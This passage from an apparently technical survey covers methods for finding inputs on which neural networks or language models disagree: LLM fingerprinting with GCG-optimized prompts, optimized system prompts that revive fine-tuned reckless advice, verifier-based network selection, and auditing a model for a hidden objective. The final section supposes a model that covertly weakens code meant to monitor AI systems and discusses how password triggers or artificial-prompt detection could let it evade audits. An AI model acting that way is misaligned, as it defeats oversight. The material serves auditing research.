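| | 4 | 100% | 0.01% |
| | 5 | 96.0% | 0.001% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 96.0% | 0.10% |
| | 4 | 97.0% | 0.01% |
| | 5 | 75.5% | 0.001% |

Even the 13-billion-weight version of the same model never gave the chosen number for a string that worked on the 7-billion-weight version. This fits the low-alignment row of the earlier table, where a search on $A$ alone is enough to separate $A$ from other models.

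But the strings were this specific only because Gubri and colleagues banned digits and 445 number-related words. Without the ban, the false positive rate for Llama-2's four-digit strings rose from 0.13% to 3.82%. When they banned only digits, one string hinted at the answer with "forty sevenones" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713, the number intended for Llama-2. Chen and colleagues' fingerprints had the same problem when the search left out the unrelated model. Gubri and colleagues suggest penalizing strings that make other models give the chosen answer, which would discourage such hints without a list of banned words, but they didn't test this.

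GCG almost always made a model give an arbitrary number that no other model gave. An input that separates $A$ from every other model is therefore easy to produce, and that result in the outcome table doesn't by itself suggest that $A$ has a hidden behavior.

TRAP tests whether a service runs one exact model, perhaps with different settings. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed their method, LLMPrint, to recognize descendants too. Each prompt asks for a random word, followed by a string that GCG optimizes to make the model slightly prefer one randomly chosen token over another. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the two tokens' logits and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the search minimizes

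$$-\log\sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-| + \beta\max\Big(0,\; \log\!\!\sum_{\text{other } k}\! e^{z_k} - z^+\Big).$$

The first term puts the preferred token ahead of the other, and the second keeps its lead small, on the assumption that a narrow preference is unlikely to recur in an unrelated model. The third keeps the pair likely relative to other tokens, so that the preference persists when the model is changed. Like TRAP, the objective uses one model.

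A fingerprint consists of 300 such prompts. The test counts how many of the 300 preferences a suspect model shares, and flags the model if the count is well above that of known unrelated models. Hu and colleagues tried it on 463 versions of five base models that had undergone further training and 230 quantized versions. These are the results when the tester sees only the suspect's text:

| Base model | True positives, further training | False positives, further training | True positives, quantized | False positives, quantized |
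|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.3% | 0% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% | 0% | 88.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 86.7% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The results were also strong when the search used only words that were single tokens for both Llama and Mistral, so the fingerprints don't merely detect differences between tokenizers. Most of the descendants that the test missed had lost much of their general ability during the later changes.

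These rates describe whole fingerprints, each of which combines 300 preferences, and individual prompts may be much less reliable. If unrelated models share each preference with a 50% chance, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the share is about 2.9 percentage points. A descendant that shares only 65% of the preferences is therefore more than five standard deviations above the chance rate.

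Hu and colleagues also retested TRAP on Llama-3-8B and got far worse results than Gubri and colleagues reported. TRAP recognized 59.6% of the versions with further training but also flagged 50.0% of unrelated models. For quantized versions, the figures were 79.2% and 59.4%. Part of the gap may arise because Gubri and colleagues measured rates per answer and Hu and colleagues measured them per model. If one match is enough to flag a model, a false positive rate of 0.2% per answer gives an unrelated model a 50% chance of being flagged within about 350 answers. Even so, the retest shows that a fingerprint optimized to identify one exact model can be a poor test of whether other models descend from it.

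Optimized prompts usually look unnatural, so a company hosting a model can often filter them out, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

### A cross-test on a base model and two descendants

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides a test on behavior that matters, unlike the arbitrary answers used in fingerprints. The researchers fine-tuned models on reckless advice about extreme sports or finance. To try to keep the recklessness out of normal use, they marked the reckless examples with a label in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), so that the model would associate the habit with the label. The label was either in English, which any user could type, or an invented token, which the researchers removed before use.

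They then used GCG to look for 20-token system prompts that would bring the recklessness back. They searched separately on the base model and each of its two fine-tuned versions, then tried each prompt on all three models. Across three base models and two subjects, this produced 18 prompts. For each model and subject, the table gives the highest share of answers that were both dangerous and believable under any of the three prompts.

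| Subject | Model | Base | English label | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Qwen3.6-27B | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance | Qwen3.6-27B | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| | OLMo-3.1-32B | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

On Gemma, prompts found on the English-label version also worked on the invented-token version, producing believable dangerous advice in 44% of answers about sports and 41% about finance. So two models fine-tuned from the same base model on similar data can share a response that the base model mostly lacks. On Qwen, no prompt had much effect on the invented-token version, although the English-label version gave bad financial advice 69% of the time.

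Most of the separation between the models disappears if answers don't have to be believable. On Gemma sports, the highest average danger score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for the base model, 0.86 for the English-label version and 0.75 for the invented-token version. The prompts also made the base model give dangerous answers, but those answers were rarely believable. Whether these inputs count as divergent therefore depends on which property of the answers one compares.

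All 18 prompts contained readable requests for bad advice, such as "WRONG advice" or "Produce misinformation", among unreadable tokens. The search used one model at a time and maximized that model's log-probability of the start of a reckless answer minus that of a safe rewrite, so a plain request for bad advice could score well even if every model followed it. Subtracting the same quantity for the base model would have penalized such requests to the extent that the base model followed them, and might have led the search to something specific to the fine-tuned version.

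## Judging what a divergent input shows

A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the largest disagreement between two networks, so a search that finds little disagreement may have been too weak to find more. Researchers can measure how much a search misses on very small networks, where a verifier can compute the true maximum, but there is no sure way to check this on large ones.

### What a failed search can hide

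Amir and colleagues call the true maximum the pairwise disagreement threshold. For networks $A$ and $B$ and a distance $d$ between their outputs, it is

$$\mathrm{PDT}(A,B) = \min\{\alpha \ge 0 : d(A(x),B(x)) \le \alpha \text{ for every } x \in S\}.$$

To compute it, they join the two networks into a larger one that passes the same input to both. They then use the verifier to check whether any input in $S$ makes the outputs differ by at least $\alpha$. The verifier returns either such an input, in which case they raise $\alpha$, or a proof that none exists, in which case they lower it. If the outputs can't differ by more than 8, they start with $\alpha = 4$, then try 6 or 2, and ten checks narrow the threshold to a range of less than 0.01.

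A network's disagreement score is its average threshold against the other networks in a group of $k$:

$$\mathrm{DS}(N_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{PDT}(N_i, N_j).$$

The 16 networks in the pole-balancing test described earlier had trained on a platform that extended 2.4 units either side of the center, while $S$ allowed cart positions out to 10. Comparing the 120 pairs of networks took 48,000 verifier queries. In each round the researchers dropped the quarter of the networks with the highest scores. Seven rounds removed all 11 poor networks and left three good ones. The procedure also removed all the poor networks in two other tests, which were four of 16 in a test on driving a car out of a valley and nine of 16 in a test on controlling internet traffic.

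Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) give the fullest comparison with gradient search in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*. They reran the selection with gradient attacks in place of the verifier and tried three rules for deciding which networks to drop. Each row of the table covers 120 pairs.

| Task | Gradient search | Same value as verifier | Lower value | No usable value | Rules that kept a poor network |
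|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, short training | One step | 70 | 50 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Traffic, short training | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Traffic, long training | One step | 111 | 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Pole on a cart | PGD with a condition | 56 | 61 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Car in a valley | PGD with a condition | 38 | 35 | 47 | 3 of 3 |

These counts don't show how large the shortfalls were, though the 2023 paper calls them significant. On traffic control, where $d$ was the difference between two outputs, PGD matched the verifier on 87% of pairs. It did much worse on the cart and the car, where $d$ covered only inputs on which both networks push in the same direction. The researchers took the largest difference for left and the largest for right, and kept the smaller value. This is an odd measure of disagreement, since it ignores inputs on which the networks push in opposite directions. It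 also makes the search harder, and for 47 of the 120 car pairs the search never found suitable inputs for both directions.

The gradient baseline was also fairly weak. The PGD algorithm, as printed, returns the last point each run reaches instead of the best one, and the suggested starting point is the middle of every input's range. Using more restarts and keeping the best point from each run would probably close part of the gap.

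When the researchers scored each pair of networks by the largest difference over 1,000 random inputs, all three rules kept only good networks on the cart task, where gradient search had kept poor ones every time. A plausible explanation is that underestimated differences can still rank networks correctly if every pair is underestimated to a similar degree, while a search that gets stuck on only some pairs can put them in the wrong order. Random sampling was also unreliable, since it let poor networks through on the car task and one of the traffic tasks.

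Verification doesn't scale to large models. Each query is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The cart networks have hidden layers of only 32 and 16 units, but a pair has 96 units in total. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, which allows up to $2^{96}$, or about $10^{29}$, patterns. The verifier rules out most of these without trying them, yet 12 of the 24,000 queries on equally small traffic networks still reached a 12-hour limit. Verifiers that always reach an answer also require piecewise-linear networks, while language models contain smooth functions such as softmax. Finally, the range of every input has to be specified in advance, which is difficult when the inputs come from another network.

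For large networks, the practical substitute is to run the search on pairs with a planted difference and measure how often it finds that difference. If it succeeds from 3 of 10 starts, the natural estimate is that 20 starts would all miss with probability $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%. But ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 10% per start, 20 starts would all miss 12% of the time. Either way, a failed search is evidence only against differences about as easy to find as the planted one.

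### Comparing a success with controls

Finding a disagreement is usually easier than judging what it shows. DeepXplore found divergent inputs in all its main tests on independently trained networks, and joint searches usually found inputs on which even near-copies disagreed. Good networks also disagree on some inputs. Among the networks that Amir and colleagues discarded, the average disagreement threshold between two good ones was 37% to 79% of the average between two poor ones, depending on the task. A single divergent input from an independently trained pair is therefore weak evidence that either network is unusual.

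The remedy is to search the control pair introduced earlier with the same objective, allowed inputs, starting points and number of steps. It is easy to give the pairs unequal budgets by mistake, and this skews the comparison because the best of many runs tends to reach a higher divergence than the best of a few. Suppose a run on any ordinary pair has a 5% chance of reaching a divergence above some level. At least one of ten runs will reach it 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty runs 92% of the time. A suspect pair that gets fifty starts can therefore look abnormal next to controls that get ten, even if it is ordinary.

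When the two networks are near-copies, the control should be a copy that was changed in a similar way but without the suspected content. For example, if someone suspects that fine-tuning gave a model a hidden behavior, a good control is the original model fine-tuned for as long on harmless text.

With independent networks, a large divergence between $A$ and $B$ doesn't show which of them is responsible. The disagreement score can help identify it, using the best value from gradient search in place of the exact threshold. Suppose one suspect and nine controls form 45 pairs. Every pair of controls reaches a divergence of 0.30, and the suspect reaches 0.45 against each control. The suspect's score is then 0.45, and each control's score is $(8 \times 0.30 + 0.45)/9 = 0.32$. The suspect stands out clearly because it barely raises the controls' scores.

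Real scores vary, so one of the ten networks will rank first. A suspect that is no different in kind from the controls has a one in ten chance of being that network. With rank alone, the only way to lower this chance is to add controls, but the number of pairs to search grows with the square of the number of networks. The times below are for a token search with ten starts per pair on one GPU, at the optimistic speed from the discussion of costs.

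| Controls | Chance that an ordinary suspect ranks first | Pairs | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 45 | 10.7 days |
| 19 | 5% | 190 | 45 days |
| 99 | 1% | 4,950 | 3.2 years |

If the behavior is rare, a suspect that ranks first among ten models may still be unlikely to have it. Suppose that one model in a hundred has the behavior and that such a model always ranks first. Out of 1,000 suspects, the 10 with the behavior rank first, and about 99 of the other 990 also rank first by chance. A suspect that ranks first then has about a 9% chance of having the behavior.

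Repeating the search with another objective on the same ten networks doesn't give a second independent one-in-ten result, because a network that is odd for a harmless reason will probably be odd again. The size of the suspect network's lead over the nine controls gives extra information, but nine controls are little evidence of how much an ordinary network can differ from the others.

The one-in-ten figure also assumes that somebody chose the suspect before seeing the scores, and that the suspect resembles the controls as much as they resemble one another. If the suspect is the only model trained mainly on Chinese text, or the only one with its tokenizer, it may rank first for that reason alone. Controls that share a base model cause a similar problem because they agree with one another, which lowers their scores.

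The earlier way to rule out effects of one training run's random start was to train each network several times and hold one instance back. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, used this design on six face-processing networks and added a check on the search. They repeated the search from a different random start to produce a second set of faces, and the same network again matched people's judgments best. This check needs no extra training, so there is little reason to skip it.

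### People as judges of images

A score can show that a network is unusual without showing whether its answers are wrong. Testing additional models helps, but if they share a mistake, the network that is right will look like the odd one. For images, people can also look at the result and judge for themselves.

The experiments on controversial stimuli, which Golan and colleagues published in 2020, are the most thorough use of human judges. For handwritten digits they compared nine networks:

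- two ordinary classifiers, one of which had also trained on images without digits;
- two recurrent classifiers, which pass information back and forth between layers;
- two adversarially trained classifiers;
- a version of one recurrent network that picks the digit it can redraw most accurately;
- two generative networks, one that compares pixels with training images and a deep one that tries to reproduce the image separately as each digit.

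Starting from white noise, they searched for images for all 90 ordered pairs of digits on each of the 36 pairs of networks, using the controversiality score described earlier. Thirty people then rated 720 of the successful images and 100 ordinary test digits, giving the probability that each digit was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Raters could give several digits a high rating or rate them all at zero, and nobody told them the right answer.

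A second experiment used seven networks and small photographs of ten kinds of object. The networks were three classifiers without adversarial training, two with it, the simple pixel-comparing network, and a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model what they look like. Sixty people took part, in two groups of thirty that saw different optimized images.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
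| Networks | 9 | 7 |
| Optimized images | 720 | 420 for each group |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60 |
| Closest to people over all images | Deep generative network | Hybrid network |
| Closest to people on ordinary images | Networks trained only to classify | A classifier first trained on ImageNet |

The researchers scored each network by correlating its probabilities with each person's ratings and averaging the results. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did, so every network differed from people in some systematic way.

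The appearance of the images depended heavily on which two networks were used in the search. Pairs of ordinary classifiers produced unreadable images with photographs, as they had with digits. On digits, searches that included an $L_2$ adversarially trained network (one trained to resist changes of limited overall size) left traces of real digits, and people tended to classify the images as that network did. On photographs, searches that set the hybrid against an adversarially trained network often produced something recognizable as the hybrid's answer. In other cases people saw the adversarially trained network's answer, both answers or neither. The pixel-comparing network did well on digits but came last on photographs, so a generative design does not guarantee good results.

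If two networks confidently classify an unrecognizable image, one as a 3 and the other as a 7, both have failed. This failure is common and doesn't reveal anything peculiar to either network. A recognizable image shows which network departs from human judgment. So when studying one network, it makes sense to pair it with the most robust reference available, even if it would be easier to find inputs on which the network being studied and an ordinary classifier disagree.

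The two bottom rows of the table show that the networks that agreed best with people overall were not the best on ordinary images. The 2022 face study recommends using accuracy on optimized images to compare networks, not as an absolute benchmark. It also notes that its winning network had an advantage because it had trained on faces from the same generator that the search used. An image generator can give a network this advantage whenever their training overlaps. The 2020 experiments were limited by using only one trained copy of each network.

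### What the disagreement is about in text

A person can see that an image shows a horse, but it is much harder to tell from a garbled prompt what two language models disagree about. The disagreement is often about something trivial.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* includes a test of this on ordinary text, without gradient search. The researchers took real users' prompts, had one of two models answer them, and ran both models over each answer. At every position, they computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, estimated from the 20 most likely tokens, and divided it by the sum of the two entropies. They then had each model continue the text 20 times from each of the positions with the highest values, and a third model described how the continuations differed.

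The differences found between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were mostly in formatting. In one case, one version opened an equation with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, and the other with one dollar sign in all 20. In another, one version marked its section titles as headings and the other put them in bold. The method found real disagreements, but none that a user would be likely to care about.

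The formula probably encourages this. Suppose one model gives two dollar signs a probability of 0.99 and the other gives one dollar sign a probability of 0.99. The KL divergence is 4.5, the entropies add up to only 0.11, and the score is about 40. Now suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, with the rest on "no". The divergence is 0.83, the entropies add up to 1.0, and the score is 0.83. The formatting choice scores almost 50 times higher because each model puts almost all its probability on one option. A gradient search that maximizes next-token divergence favors such cases in much the same way.

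The same paper shows that a rare difference between models can matter more than a common one. One of its test models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Another language model read pairs of complete answers and proposed differences, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers were noticeably shorter on 83% of prompts. Its harmful advice appeared on only 3.4%, although the judge attributed it to the right model every time. An auditor who looked only at the most common difference would have reported the change in length and missed the harmful advice.

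When the divergent input comes from a token search, the prompt itself also needs explaining. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied what such prompts consist of. They used GCG to find garbled prompts that had nearly the same effect on a model as readable ones, for 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories. They gave the small model a vocabulary of whole words so that its prompts would be easier to interpret. They then removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's answers changed, using the answer-level KL divergence described earlier:

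$$s_i = \mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$.

One token usually accounted for most of a prompt's effect on the model's answers. A garbled prompt that began "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes" stood in for a sentence about a boy named Bob showing a picture he had printed. Removing its final exclamation mark changed the answers by 14.0, removing "Timothy" changed them by 2.6, and removing any other token changed them by at most 0.7. The readable sentence showed a similar pattern, with its final full stop scoring 17.8 and "Bob" only 1.1. Across the models, nouns generally made up the largest share of tokens, and punctuation was especially common among the most influential ones.

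The clearest difference was that the optimized prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Their tokens were also spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means that every token appears equally often, the optimized prompts scored 0.90 for the small model and 0.93 for the open model Pythia-1.4B, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for readable prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned too little about rare tokens, which could make those tokens stand out during the search.

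These searches looked for agreement between two prompts on one model, so a search for disagreement between models may favor different tokens. But the same removal test can be applied to a divergent input by deleting each token in turn, measuring how far $D$ falls, and continuing to delete those that hardly matter. If only a few content words remain, they may indicate a subject on which the models disagree. One of the garbled prompts in the study served as a substitute for a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation website, and its second most influential token was "URL". If the disagreement instead depends on one rare token or a piece of punctuation, the more likely explanation is that the token appeared less often in one model's training data. One can check this quickly by replacing the rare token with a common synonym.

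### Looking for a hidden objective

Suppose the suspect model writes good code but covertly weakens any program meant to monitor AI systems. Nobody intended this, and the reference models don't do it. A search for disagreement might find a prompt that triggers the behavior. The closest successful test on images is DeepXplore's search for mislabeled digits, where a clean network was available for comparison and the two relevant classes were known. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither advantage and therefore needs several kinds of evidence.

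Recurrence is the easiest sign to check. If eight of ten searches from unrelated starting texts end in prompts about monitoring or logging, and searches on control pairs end in prompts about scattered subjects, the cause is probably something specific to the suspect model. A recurring subject is better evidence than a recurring string, because ten searches that all end with the same strange token have most likely found a quirk of the vocabulary.

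A pattern that a person can put into words is better evidence, because other people can test it. The auditor might guess that the suspect leaves gaps in monitoring code, and should then test the guess on prompts that played no part in forming it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* proposes measuring frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the described difference appears at all, and accuracy is how often, when it appears, it goes in the predicted direction. Multiplying frequency by (2 × accuracy − 1) combines them, but the result can be the same for a rare, consistent difference as for a common, inconsistent one, and the rare, consistent one is far more worrying as a sign of a hidden objective. For example, a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the suspect gets 0.1, and so does a difference that appears on every prompt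 but in the suspect only 55% of the time.

The best evidence is the suspect model misbehaving on requests real users might send. If it weakens ordinary monitoring code but leaves other code alone, while the controls weaken neither, the auditor no longer needs the garbled prompt.

Tests on natural prompts can still miss a behavior if the prompts are poorly chosen. The same paper examined the Gemma model mentioned earlier that assumes its user is female. The model shows this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But an AI rater judged only 57 of 1,000 real users' prompts likely to bring it out, and on those 57 both the original and the fine-tuned model made the assumption less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. An auditor with only these prompts would have found no problem with the model. Failure to reproduce a behavior on natural prompts is weak evidence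 that the model lacks it, unless the prompts closely match the topic of the divergent prompt.

Several objections apply even to a careful search.

One objection is that the search may create the behavior it appears to find. GCG can make a model name an arbitrary number that no other model names, so it can presumably also make an honest model write one bad line of code. Running the search with the roles reversed helps address this. If the search, given an equal budget, can make each control write the bad line while the suspect doesn't, the original result is weak evidence against the suspect. Reproducing the behavior on natural prompts answers the objection more fully, because those prompts haven't been optimized.

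The largest disagreements may also have nothing to do with the objective. Formatting differences can produce large divergences, while a model that subtly sabotages code might differ from its peers by only a few tokens. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking questions with fixed answers, such as whether a given program is safe to run, and maximizing the models' disagreement on "yes" and "no" alone. This only helps if the auditor already has some idea what to ask. Amir and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which assumes that a task has a single right solution and may therefore reject a network that solves it in a different but valid way.

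A flaw that both networks share is harder to deal with, because $D$ stays low wherever they misbehave together. References with different training data, developers and methods make a shared flaw less likely. A flaw can cause trouble even if only some of the networks share it. Amir and colleagues repeated their selection on the car task with four poor networks and varying numbers of good ones. With eight good networks, a random pick from the networks that survived selection was good 99% of the time, averaged over the possible groups. With four it was good 87% of the time, and with two, 63%, compared with 33% for a random pick without selection. The method still helped when most of the networks were bad, presumably because they were bad in different ways. If most language models acquired the same hidden tendency from human text or from training on human approval, an honest model would have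 the highest disagreement score. Comparing models can't correct for that, so some outside standard of right behavior is necessary.

A model might also behave differently on garbled prompts than on real ones. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a small part of a model's internal activations, and these could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, so the activations contain information about whether a prompt is artificial. There's no evidence that any model uses this information to hide an objective, but if one did, a search confined to unreadable strings could miss it. Starting from real prompts and penalizing unnatural text would make such hiding harder, but it would also restrict the search.

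The most serious technical problem, raised in the discussion of costs, is a trigger that has no effect until it is nearly complete, which leaves the search no gradient to follow. An eight-token password from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{36}$ possibilities, far too many for restarts or random sampling to cover. There are only partial solutions. A trigger made of meaningful words may appear in ordinary documents, so running both models over a large body of real text could catch it without any gradient. A hidden objective that arose by accident also seems more likely to respond to a general kind of situation than to an exact string, so an input that partly matches the situation might have a partial effect that the gradient can follow. This does not help against somebody who deliberately trained in a password.
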